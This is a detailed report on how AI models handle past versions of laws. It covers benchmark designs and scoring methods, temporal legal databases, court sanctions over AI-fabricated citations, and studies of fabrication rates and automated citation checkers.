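| Qwen2.5-7B (the base model), from memory | 36.4 | 33.5 | 49.6 |

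LegalSearch-R1's large lead is in recitation, where its database contains the correct text. A typical question gives the date as March 2004 and asks for Article 46 of the Criminal Procedure Law then in effect. The score shows that the system can find a named article in the right version, which is useful. But the models answering from memory had no such database, and the comparison would be fairer if DeepSeek-V3.2 were given the same one.

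On the six other tasks, LegalSearch-R1 leads DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, by less than one point. But these tasks provide little evidence about past law. Only 5 of the 128 consultation questions and 16 of the 128 case analyses mention a year. Nearly all the questions on criminal charges mention one, but a case can mention a year without depending on a law that has changed.

### Recitation by amendment year

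Models without the database recited versions from 2021 and 2022 best. The paper attributes this peak to the models' training cutoffs. That explanation is doubtful because two of the models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, were released in 2025, and their training data almost certainly extends well past 2022. The models may instead have recited those versions best because people have quoted them most often.

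The test set has 128 recitation questions for 13 versions, about ten per version, so the choice of articles could also affect the shape of the curve. LegalSearch-R1 averages 96.7, which leaves little room for a similar pattern.

### Three wills and two laws

One worked example shows how the web and the database can complement each other. A couple made a handwritten will in 2001, a notarized one in 2002 and an audio recording in 2004, each conflicting with the last, and both died in 2004. Under China's old Succession Law, a recording could not revoke a notarized will, so the 2002 will prevails, whereas under the Civil Code the recording would prevail as the latest will.

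LegalSearch-R1 searched the web and found that the rule had changed in 2021. It then looked up the statutes in its database and correctly chose the notarized will. A database lookup alone might not have shown that there were two rules, and the web results did not contain the exact text.

According to the paper, the date filter returned the old law instead of the Civil Code. But the printed search results for queries specifying 2004 include both the old law and articles of the Code, which have been in force only since 2021. In this case the model, rather than the filter, selected the right version.

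### Recording two dates for each version

The databases described so far record when each version was in force, which is enough for most questions but not for those about retroactive changes. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* argues that a legal database needs two time axes. Valid time is when a rule has legal effect, and transaction time is when the official record contained it.

The German act of 2024 provides an example. The gazette published it on 29 October 2024, but its change to the law on pension overviews took effect from 1 January 2024. A database with both dates can answer these questions:

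| Which wording applies to this day? | According to the record of 1 June 2024 | According to the record of 1 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2023 | Old | Old |
| 1 March 2024 | Old | New |
| 1 December 2024 | Old | New |

The middle row shows why the second date matters. Someone who now asks which wording applies to 1 March 2024 needs the new wording, but someone who asks what an official could have read on that day needs the old wording. A database that stored only the period of legal effect would return the new wording for both questions.

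The same distinction helps with the postponement of the high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act. The record of 1 July 2026 listed 2 August 2026 as the date the rules would start to apply to recruitment software. By 1 August, the date in the record had changed to 2 December 2027.

de Martim (2025), in *Deterministic Legal Agents*, specifies how a language model could query such a database. The model calls a function with three inputs: the provision, the day the rule applies to, and the day whose record the database should use. The function returns the matching versions, each with its period of validity and the act that created it. It can also return the period of applicability, which may differ from the period of validity.

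The language model interprets the question, helps identify the provision and writes the answer, while an ordinary program handles the dates. The model does not write its own database queries because it could omit the date filter, and the query would still run and return the wrong law without an error message.

The design also addresses two problems described earlier. A search for a provision can include a date, so "Article 11" can return one rule for a date before a renumbering and another for a date after it. The database stores unchanged text only once, so near-identical copies are less likely to fill the search results.

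de Martim presents a specification with examples and reports no accuracy figures. The function also returns every version that was valid on the given day and leaves the choice between them to the model, so the problem of the governing date remains. The answers also depend on complete data. Someone has to turn each amending act into a list of exact changes, and de Martim's earlier paper on the underlying data model describes doing this automatically at scale as a significant practical challenge.

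### Rulings that leave the text unchanged

A database of dated texts works well when a change in the law appears in the text. Brazil's Constitution has listed housing among the social rights since February 2000, so a database can show that the list did not include it in 1999. A search by similarity alone could easily return the wrong version, because successive versions of the article differ by only a few words.

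Court rulings are harder to represent. The constitutional provision on the presumption of innocence has had the same wording since 1988, but *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* traces several reversals in its effect:

| Ruling | Could a sentence begin once an appeal court had confirmed the conviction? |
|---|---|
| 1991 | Yes |
| 2009 | No, only after the final judgment |
| 2016 | Yes |
| 2019 | No, only after the final judgment |

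In 2024 the Supreme Court added an exception that lets sentences imposed by juries begin immediately.

A database could in principle record each ruling as an event that changes a provision's effect, as it would an amendment. Its editors would have to decide which rulings bind people other than the parties and whether each one applies to earlier events. A court may also abandon an earlier ruling without saying so. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* recommends that the system flag such cases for a lawyer instead of resolving them automatically. When two courts read the same provision differently, the database has to record both readings and where each applies.

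The German and Chinese databases contain only statutes. LegalSearch-R1 can search the web for rulings, but the German results suggest that web searches work less well for older dates. If someone asked whether a Brazilian defendant could have gone to prison in 2017 before the final judgment, a database of dated texts would return the right wording of the Constitution but not the 2016 ruling that allowed it.

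## How the tests score an answer

A model's score depends partly on what the researchers accept as correct. In a test on past law, someone has to establish what the law was on a given date, write it down in an answer key, and decide how closely an answer must match it. A mistake at any step can raise or lower the score without any change in the model.

### Where the answer key comes from

The simplest answer keys come from official date records, such as those Li and colleagues used for their questions on Chinese statutes. Such a key takes little work to make and is hard to dispute, but its typical error is to give a whole act one date when its provisions have several. For the German act of 2024, the key would list 1 January 2025 for every provision, and an answer of 30 October 2024 for the new rules on transfer-price records would be marked wrong even though it is correct.

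Renumbering a law's articles can confuse even the people who write the answer key. Xu and colleagues asked a model for Article 11 of China's Administrative Litigation Law as of June 2017. Their key correctly gives a sentence about prosecutors supervising administrative cases, but the model recited the list of official acts that people can challenge, which was Article 12 at the time. In explaining the model's error, Xu and colleagues mistakenly say that the prosecutors' sentence was also Article 12.

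An answer key can also come from pairs of amended texts. Prior and colleagues had a model compare two successive versions of a German provision, confirm that the change affected something like a right, a deadline or an amount, and write a case dated so that one version governed. The typical error is a question whose answer doesn't depend on the change. Reviewers removed these, along with questions that covered only an editorial change, combined several issues or had a legal mistake in the answer. Comparing two texts can also miss a transitional clause elsewhere. For example, such a key would apply the new rule on the written form of commercial leases from 1 January 2025, although many older leases stayed under the old rule for another year.

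Huang and colleagues took their answer key from the courts' citations, which a program extracted from the judgments. A Chinese court that decides a case under the old law may also cite a more specific article of the Civil Code to support its reasoning, and the program can't distinguish the law the court applied from the law it cited only for support. The citations also determined whether a case counted as an old-law or a new-law case, so if a judge applied the wrong version, the case is in the wrong group and has the wrong answer.

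Expert lists tend to be incomplete, as the US government's survey of unemployment law was. That survey also didn't cite the underlying law, so anyone checking an entry had to repeat the research. Lists can also be unclear about which period they cover. STARA lost credit for reporting Michigan's expired benefit formula, although the question hadn't said whether expired rules counted. Afane and colleagues recommend stating the period a question covers and how to treat expired rules that remain in the code.

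### Three answers to the auditor's case

The auditor's case from the German test shows how much the scoring method matters. A company lost €1.2 million after a negligent audit in March 2020, and the question is whether it can claim the full amount from the auditor.

The answer is no, because section 323 of the Commercial Code then capped liability for negligence at €1 million, as a paper by the Bundestag's research service confirms. Listed companies had a separate cap. Under today's cap of €1.5 million, the answer would be yes.

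Prior and colleagues' rubric has four criteria, each scored from 0 to 1. The criteria are whether the conclusion is right, whether the reasoning supports it, whether the answer identifies the necessary provisions, and whether it applies the right version of them. The table shows three invented answers scored on these criteria, with the outcome scored only as yes or no.

| Answer | Outcome | Reasoning | Legal basis | Version |
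|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "No, only €1 million. The auditor breached sections 317 and 322 and is liable under section 323, which capped damages at €1 million in March 2020." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: "Yes. The auditor breached sections 317 and 322 and is liable under section 323, which caps damages at €1.5 million." | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| C: "No. Under section 323, auditors are liable only for deliberate breaches, so the company gets nothing." | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

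A yes-or-no test gives full marks to answer C, which is right by luck, and none to answer B. But a company that relied on C would give up a claim worth €1 million, while one that relied on B would sue for €200,000 too much. Averaging the four criteria doesn't separate the two answers, since both average 0.375. Asking how much the company can claim would reveal C's error.

### How yes-or-no questions hide failure

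Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, with an even chance each time. Its expected score is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

A model that knew none of the answers would then score 50%, and a model with a score of 70% knew only 40% of them.

The German results show a similar gap. When Claude Opus 4.5 chose sections from a date-filtered table of contents, it reached the right outcome on 79% of the questions that needed several provisions. Only 37% of its answers to those questions had fully correct reasoning, and 35% had a fully correct legal basis.

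Counting only full marks, on the other hand, can make a model's answers look worse than they are. On recent changes in the law, none of ChatGPT-5.1's answers from memory earned full marks for reasoning, and Prior and colleagues say its reasoning score fell to 0%. But its average reasoning score was about 0.2, so some answers earned partial credit. A test should report both the average score and the share of answers with full marks, because they measure different things.

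### Exact matching

Exact matching gives credit only if the answer is identical to the key. It works well for effective dates, provided the program treats "27 August 2009" and "2009-08-27" as the same date. It works less well for version names, where an answer that omits a label can receive no credit.

An unfinished answer also scores zero, as with some of Qwen3.5-9B's version names. On 180 questions from Li and colleagues about whether a legal right had expired, that model hit its length limit on 41. It scored 57% overall and 74% on the questions it finished. A user would get 57% under that limit, but 74% is closer to what the model can do, although the questions it finished may have been easier.

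### Text overlap

When a model has to recite a provision, researchers often measure how much of its wording matches the original. ROUGE-L, one such measure, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. If that series has $L$ words and the two texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the version that weights recall and precision equally is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

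Take the German tenancy rule since 2025, with this reference answer: "The tenant must declare the objection to the termination in text form."

| Answer | Correct? | $L$ | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The tenant must declare the objection to the termination in writing." | No | 10 | 20/23 = 0.87 |
| "An email is enough to object, because the law requires only text form." | Yes | 4 | 8/25 = 0.32 |

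The wrong answer scores almost three times as high as the correct one. Successive versions of a provision often differ by only a few words, so a high score doesn't show that the model recited the right version.

Xu and colleagues used several text-overlap measures, and their examples show what these can miss. When asked for Article 63 of the Road Traffic Safety Law, DeepSeek-R1 recited all of Article 62 first. Recall was still perfect because every word of Article 63 was there, and only precision suffered. In another answer, the model added a garbled rule that sent seized property to the court instead of the state treasury, a difference of only a few characters. Text overlap measures how closely a model copies a text, but a lawyer still has to check whether the differences matter.

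### Rubrics and model judges

A rubric lists the criteria for a good answer and how to score each one. It can give credit for a correct paraphrase, but what the total measures depends on the criteria. Xu and colleagues also tested legal reasoning on 254 cases that China's Supreme People's Court had published as guidance, using the court's own reasoning as the reference. Three of their five criteria concerned presentation (structure, clarity and conciseness). OpenAI's o1 scored 18.6 out of 20 for conciseness and 8.9 for reasoning. A rubric for past law needs a separate criterion for using the right version of the law, as in the German test, so that good presentation can't make up for applying the wrong one.

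Experts are slow and expensive, so many studies use a model judge. Researchers then have to compare the judge's grades with people's. Xu and colleagues had three legal experts grade answers to 20 cases. The experts' grades correlated at 0.96 with each other and at 0.82 with the model judge's. Two different model judges correlated at 0.98 with each other, but they could share the same mistakes. The 0.98 may also come from the ten models' average ratings, which vary less randomly than ratings of single answers.

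The two judges, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1, were also among the models they graded, and they placed first and second. Both judges produced the same ranking, so DeepSeek-R1 ranked Gemini-2.5-Pro above itself. This is some evidence that the judges did not simply favor their own answers, but a judge that was not being tested would have been better.

### Cohen's kappa

A judge can agree with an expert by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

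$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the two graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each kept the same totals of passes and fails but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a judge and an expert each pass 50 out of 100 answers and agree on 90. Chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is 0.8. If each passes 90 answers and they still agree on 90, chance agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to 0.44. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many answers passed.

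Prior and colleagues had a legal expert grade 192 answers to 48 questions. The judge's agreement with the expert was 0.86 for outcome but only 0.55 for legal basis. They explain that an outcome is nearly always right or wrong, while deciding which provisions an answer had to cite takes more judgment. In the auditor's case, for example, the reference answer also cites section 316, on the duty to have the accounts audited, which Answer A leaves out. One grader might deduct points for the omission, while another might consider the section too obvious to need citing.

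Uneven scores probably explain only a small part of the difference. Averaged across models and settings, about 55% of answers got full marks for outcome and 26% for legal basis. If a grade is treated simply as full marks or not, a kappa of 0.86 for outcome corresponds to agreement on about 93% of answers. The same agreement on legal basis would still give a kappa of about 0.82. A kappa of 0.55 implies agreement on only about 83%, so the judge and the expert really did disagree more often. (This is a rough calculation, because the graders could also give partial marks and the paper does not explain how it grouped them.)

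Because the test used only one expert, we can't know whether a second lawyer would have agreed with that expert more closely than the judge did. The judge's overall agreement with the expert was lower for questions about older law (0.70) than for recent changes (0.82), and lower for answers from memory or web search (0.59 to 0.64) than for answers from filtered retrieval (0.73 to 0.81). The grades are therefore probably least reliable for questions about older law answered without the database.

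### The margin of error on 84 questions

Even with perfect grading, a different set of questions would have produced a different score. For a score $p$ on $n$ independent questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The German test has 84 questions that require several provisions to answer. If a model scores 50% on them, the margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.25/84} = 0.107$, or about 11 percentage points. Its true success rate on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 61%. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions, or 336.

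The margin for the difference between two models would be about 15 points if each had answered its own set of 84 questions. When both answer the same questions, a paired comparison is more precise. Suppose one model alone is right on 14 questions, the other alone is right on 4, and they do equally well on the rest. The difference is 12 points, with a margin of about 10, so it is probably not due to chance. Prior and colleagues compared search methods on the same questions but used a test designed for separate samples, which may have hidden some smaller differences.

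The margin of error covers only the chance involved in which questions were drawn. If an answer key is wrong on 5% of the law, adding more questions from the same source won't correct it.

### Lawyers and AI tools on 200 questions

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared AI tools with lawyers on 200 questions about US law, one of which was later dropped. Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Hastings supplied the questions and reference answers. Three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT answered the questions in July 2025. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions and could use any research tools except generative AI.

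Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. At least two people graded each answer, and a third checked every zero. The total weighted three criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: is the substance correct and complete? | 0–3 | 50% |
| Authoritativeness: do relevant and valid sources support it? | 0–3 | 40% |
| Appropriateness: could a lawyer send it to a colleague or client? | 0–2 | 10% |

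The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT and the legal products both averaged 80%. The legal products scored six points higher than ChatGPT on authoritativeness, probably because they could search legal databases.

The lawyers' lower score may not mean they knew less law. They had fewer zeros than the AI products, and Vals AI thinks their shorter answers often left out details from the reference answer. For example, they scored 18% on a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission can regulate nonprofits, because they said little about the exceptions, while the AI products scored at least 80%. The lawyers did much better on a California question in which "sponsor" and "broker" referred to the sale of securities. Some AI products misread these words as real estate terms.

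Some of the published comparisons between AI products and lawyers are inconsistent. The AI products reportedly beat the lawyers by an average of 31 points on 150 questions, and lost by an average of 9 points on the questions where the lawyers did better. By those figures, the AI products' overall lead should be about 21 points, but the reported lead is five to nine points. One of the comparisons may use the best AI score on each question instead of the average AI score.

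Vendors had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication, so the results don't represent the whole market. Vals AI also has a customer relationship with at least one of the vendors.

The study reports no separate score for historical questions, and its published examples are about current law. Under its grading guide, a source is valid if it exists and "remains good law", and an answer citing relevant law that has since been amended or superseded gets two of the three points for authoritativeness. An otherwise perfect answer would then score 87%. On a question about 2020, a grader who followed this rule could deduct the same 13 percentage points from an answer that correctly cited the law of 2020, if that law has since changed, unless the reference answer listed the old version.

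An answer key can go out of date within months. One question was how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The reference answer, written as of March 2025, named Colorado, Maryland and New York, but noted that Colorado's program would end on 1 July. The tools answered after that date, and ChatGPT named only two states, which Vals AI accepts as the ones with laws still in effect. The question gave no date, so both "three" and "two" could be defended.

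### Other threats to validity

The answers may already be in a model's training data. Prior et al. and Li et al. have put their questions online, and the Chinese judgments Huang et al. used were public from the start. A newer model may have been trained on a judgment together with the laws the court cited. Vals AI reduced this risk by keeping its questions from the vendors. But training on the answers would normally raise scores, so it can't easily explain why models do so badly on old law.

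One Gemini model wrote the German questions and reference answers, and another graded the responses. None of the tested models was a Gemini, so the judge wasn't grading answers from its own model family. But both Gemini models could make the same mistake about the law, and only the human reviewers could catch it. The written cases are also tidier than real files because they contain little beyond the facts needed for the answer.

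When a test requires a strict answer format, a model can score poorly because its answers are unusable, even if it knows the law. In Huang and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 0.72 on new-law cases at extra-high reasoning effort and 0.31 at maximum effort. Unfinished or unreadable answers are a more likely cause than a loss of knowledge about the Civil Code, but the paper doesn't explain the drop.

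A model's name may not identify which model someone tested. Huang and colleagues reached DeepSeek-V3.2 through two service names that DeepSeek reassigned to another model, V4-Flash, on 24 April 2026. Anyone who repeated the test under those names in May would have tested a different model. Many of the other scores are for models from 2025, so they are weak evidence about the tools that lawyers use in late 2026.

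The tests also cover few legal systems. Most of the evidence on choosing between versions of a law comes from China and Germany, with smaller tests in France, Norway and Thailand. Prior and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply in common-law countries, where court decisions as well as statutes change the law. A firm in London or Sydney would learn more from a small test of its own than from these results.

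### A test for a law library or firm

1. Choose about 50 amendments from the firm's own practice areas. Include some with transitional clauses and some from before 2010. Take the old and new wording from the official gazette or a reliable database of past versions.
2. Write two questions for each amendment, with the same facts but one date before the change and one after it, so that the correct answer differs. Ask for an amount, a deadline or the required form instead of a yes or no.
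3. Have two lawyers work out each answer separately and settle any differences. Record the governing date, the provisions, the version, the source and the day they checked it.
4. Add about ten questions that ask for a complete list of changes and ten with a false premise, such as an amendment that never happened. Score these separately.
5. Keep the questions private, and check that the vendor won't train on them. Ask each one in a new session, at least three times, and record the product, its settings and the date.
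6. Remove the product's name from the answers and grade them on outcome, reasoning, legal basis and version. Open every cited source. A second lawyer should grade a sample of about 50 answers. If a model judge does the rest, compare it with the lawyers on each criterion first.
7. Count a pair as correct only if both answers are right. A tool that always applies current law would get half the individual questions right but none of the pairs. With 50 pairs, a score of 50% has a margin of about 14 points, so small differences between products mean little.
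8. Before reporting the results, recheck the key wherever a tool gave a well-sourced answer that contradicts it. Repeat the test when the vendor changes the model or the database, and replace any questions that have become public.

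## Errors in court filings and how they are caught

An error in a court filing stays there until the opposing lawyer, a clerk or the judge finds it, because courts have no answer key like the ones used to check a model's answers in the tests described so far.

### From *Mata v. Avianca* to 2,184 decisions

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, the claimant's lawyers cited at least six decisions that did not exist. They had used ChatGPT for research because their subscription gave them little access to federal cases. When the airline and the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel penalized the two lawyers and their firm, mainly for standing by the cases after they were challenged. He fined them $5,000 and made them write to each judge named on an invented opinion.

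The case is an early entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin's database of decisions from around the world. He includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on false material from AI, and a few in which AI use remained an allegation.

| Date | Decisions listed | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
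| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The 2025 counts come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the October count comes from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. The list's growth sped up during 2025 and then held steady. But its growth rate depends on how quickly Charlotin and his contributors find decisions, so it may not match what is happening in the courts.

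Vaquill also broke down the 1,492 American entries, attributing 885 to people representing themselves and 587 to lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Only 116 of the 587 record a professional sanction, since many courts just issued a warning. None of these figures is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI or how many errors went unnoticed.

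Other counts use different criteria. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 British cases by late October, including suspected ones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). Some involved statutes that do not exist.

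### What courts punished in 2026

Professional research tools have not prevented these errors. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", as Vaquill reports. Ordinary web searches can also introduce such errors. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited an invented precedent to the High Court in London, apparently from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search (quoted by the blogger guestposter, 2026, in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court*).

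Deleting an invented case does not correct the argument that relied on it. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal court in Oregon called it a coverup when a filing removed the fake cases but kept the statements of law that relied on them. A second order in March 2026 brought the penalties and fees to $110,204, the highest figure for any American entry involving a lawyer.

Filings can also misrepresent real cases. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who had put invented quotations into a filing. The lawyer's correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

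Courts say that lawyers would have fared better if they had admitted their errors early and fully. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practice before it for six months, but wrote that a lesser penalty might have been enough if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologized when they first corrected the filing. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer on 24 November 2026 for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other violations.

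Opposing lawyers find many of these errors, but the work is expensive. A New York federal judge ordered one lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). Courts also cannot rely on opposing lawyers to catch errors, since those lawyers may be using AI too. In June 2026, a judge removed lawyers from a case after finding that both sides had used AI to argue it (Amir, 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*).

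### Repealed and misquoted law

Charlotin's database has a category for repealed law, but few entries are in it. The table covers 50 consecutive entries, for decisions dated 4 to 17 November 2025. One entry can have several problems.

| Problem | Entries out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Invented source or other material | 39 |
| Misrepresented source or other material | 21 |
| False or allegedly false quotation | 16 |
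| Repealed law | 2 |

The list has two entries for repealed law. In *Lewis v. Eagle County*, a lawyer in Colorado relied on repealed law, cited four invented cases and misrepresented four more. The court imposed a $3,000 fine and $25,000 in costs. In the other case, before a Quebec tribunal, a person without a lawyer relied on repealed law, misquoted one legal provision and misrepresented another. The list shows no penalty for that filing. Because both filings had other errors, neither shows that relying on repealed law alone would have put a filing on the list.

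Misquoted legislation appears in a few more entries. The only problem listed for *Coulson v. ASB Bank*, in New Zealand's High Court, is a false quotation from a legal provision. In a California case, a lawyer cited nonexistent cases and misquoted a section of the state's Civil Code. Colombia's Supreme Court quashed a judge's order that contained false quotations from case law, and the database lists the judge as the apparent user of AI.

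Counts like these probably miss most errors about past law. An invented case is strong evidence of AI use, but citations to outdated statutes are not, because lawyers made them long before chatbots existed. A judge who corrects an outdated citation therefore has little reason to mention AI, and the database excludes decisions that do not mention it. The judge may also miss the error, because a search for a repealed section often finds it, and its wording may match the filing's quotation.

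A brief that applies today's provision to events before its effective date is even harder to spot than one that cites repealed law, because the provision it cites is in force. Huang and colleagues found this bias toward newer law in Chinese cases, but a category for repealed law would not include it.

### Do newer models invent fewer cases?

Court decisions cannot show whether models have improved, because more people use the models every year. Liu and colleagues tested this directly in a May 2026 paper. They took filings in which courts had found invented citations, worked out prompts that could have produced them, and gave 92 such prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They then looked up more than 8,000 case citations in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free collection of American court opinions.

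A citation counted as fabricated if the case did not exist or if its name and its reference belonged to different cases. The fabrication rate was about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models, fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, and rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. The increase is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

These rates are per citation, and a filing contains many. If a document has $n$ citations and each is fabricated with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one fabricated citation is

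$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The models averaged about 11 citations per document. The chance that a document of that length contains at least one fabricated citation is 13% at the GPT-4o rate and 53% at the GPT-5.1 rate. Fabricated citations probably cluster in some documents, which would lower both figures. But newer models cite more cases per document, which would raise the figure for GPT-5.1.

Newer models also cite less famous cases, which take longer to check. Half of the cases GPT-3.5 cited had been cited more than 500 times elsewhere, while the median for one GPT-4o model was 105. The GPT-4o family cited the most obscure cases but had the lowest fabrication rate, so obscurity alone does not explain why fabrication rose again.

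The description of the experiment does not mention web search. It lists the models by their names in OpenAI's programming interface, where developers normally have to add search themselves. The models therefore probably answered from memory, and someone using ChatGPT in a browser might see fewer invented cases. The revised paper of June 2026 reports the same eight models, so the series ends with GPT-5.1.

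These rates leave out real cases cited for points they do not support. The study also left out statutes, so a filing that cited only repealed sections would have had a fabrication rate of zero.

### An automated citation checker

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could find such errors. They took 1,000 passages from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 case descriptions, most of them wrong, that models had written for the study by Dahl and colleagues. The final test used 390 of these 1,300 texts.

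The checker was an agent, a model that can take a series of actions before it answers. It could take up to 30 steps per passage to look up citations, search the web and read opinions, and it kept notes on what it had confirmed. The June revision repeated the test with GPT-5 and added Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8. The table shows the share of each type of error that the agents found, followed by their overall scores.

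| Error | Example | GPT-5, May | GPT-5, June | Claude Code, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and reference do not match | *Boone v. Vinson* with the reference for *Cinel v. Connick* | 97.1% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | Page 511 instead of 514 | 18.2% | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | "resides within those exclusions" instead of "falls within those carve-outs" | 82.6% | 95.2% | 71.7% |
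| Misrepresented content | A case cited for a rule it does not contain | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| **Recall, all errors** | | 82.8% | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| **Precision** | | 47.6% | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| **F1** | | 60.5% | 55.0% | 68.8% |

(The percentages by type imply slightly different numbers of planted errors for the two June columns, so small differences between those columns mean little.)

Anyone who knows only the recall $R$ and the F1 can work out the precision:

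$$P = \frac{F_1 \times R}{2R - F_1} = \frac{0.605 \times 0.828}{1.656 - 0.605} = 0.477$$

This agrees with the published 47.6%, apart from rounding. A clerk who read 100 flags from the May version would find about 48 real errors and 52 false alarms. About ten more errors would have no flag. The flags are useful as a list of places to look, but a clerk could not strike out a citation just because it was flagged, or assume that a passage without a flag is correct.

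The share of false alarms would probably be higher with ordinary briefs. About a quarter of the citations in the full dataset contain an error. If only 5% of a brief's citations were wrong, and the agent's rates of flagging good and bad citations stayed the same, only about one flag in eight would be right. This estimate is rough because the agent flags pieces of text, not whole citations.

Which agent is better depends on who uses it. For every 100 errors, GPT-5 in June found 84 and raised about 122 false alarms, while Claude Code found 63 and raised about 20. Each additional error that GPT-5 found came with almost five additional false alarms. A lawyer about to file a brief might accept the extra false alarms, because a missed error can end in a sanction. A clerk with dozens of filings to screen might prefer Claude Code because it raises fewer of them.

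### Page numbers and missing cases

In the May test, GPT-5 found more than 80% of misquotations and misrepresented holdings but only 18.2% of wrong page references. An agent can find a misquotation using only the text of the opinion, but to find a wrong page it also needs the page breaks of the printed reports, which for many cases only Westlaw and LexisNexis have.

The June result of 52.8% suggests that the setup caused much of the failure. According to the May paper, public collections do not include official page numbers, but according to the revision, they only sometimes lack them. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. But even with the cited text, models in Verma's test often missed wrong page citations.

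Gaps in the free collection also cause false alarms. About 10% of the citations in the original briefs returned no result in CourtListener, often because they used a Westlaw or Lexis number. Among 132 genuine citations of this kind in the June test, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% as errors, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%.

The better agents looked for other evidence. GPT-5 accepted one citation that was missing from CourtListener after finding a federal court document that quoted it. The citation was genuine, but this method can fail because judges who criticize invented citations often repeat them in their opinions. An editor's note in the published decision in *Montgomery v. AFL-CIO* warns that some of the citations discussed in the decision do not exist, and the publisher removed the links. An agent that saw only a line from such an opinion could mistake a fake citation for a real one.

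Models do much better when they have the whole opinion and a single claim to check. In *When Citations Mislead*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models decisions from New York's highest court with short descriptions of them, and asked whether the decision supported the description, contradicted it or did not address it. The best models answered correctly up to 97% of the time. The models found contradictions more easily than missing support, and did worst when a description mentioned a plausible precedent that the decision never cites. A model wrote most of the 3,396 descriptions, so real briefs may be harder. Still, the result suggests that getting the right text is a large part of the problem.

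### What lawyers have to check

In American federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for it, whichever tool wrote the draft. The filing's legal claims must rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 says the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, and that managers must set clear policies on AI. According to Vaquill, the Ninth Circuit said in *Lnu* that a lawyer who learns of an error must immediately tell the court and the other side and disclose the error's source.

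Some courts have written more specific rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Florida's Supreme Court now requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate about AI use with every filing but decided against it.

Florida's wording, read literally, allows a lawyer to cite a repealed statute, because the statute exists, at least in the archives, and the lawyer may have cited it accurately. The general duty under Rule 11 is broader, because an argument based on law that did not govern the events has no basis in existing law. But a lawyer who checks only what Florida's rule specifically requires could still cite the wrong version of a statute.

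### Who can look up the law

People without lawyers account for about 60% of the American entries in Charlotin's database, and they have the least access to tools for checking citations. PACER, the official system for federal court records, charges by the page. A single search in a commercial database can cost up to $100. CourtListener is free, but Liu and colleagues point out that it is incomplete and does not show whether a decision is still good law or a later court has overruled it.

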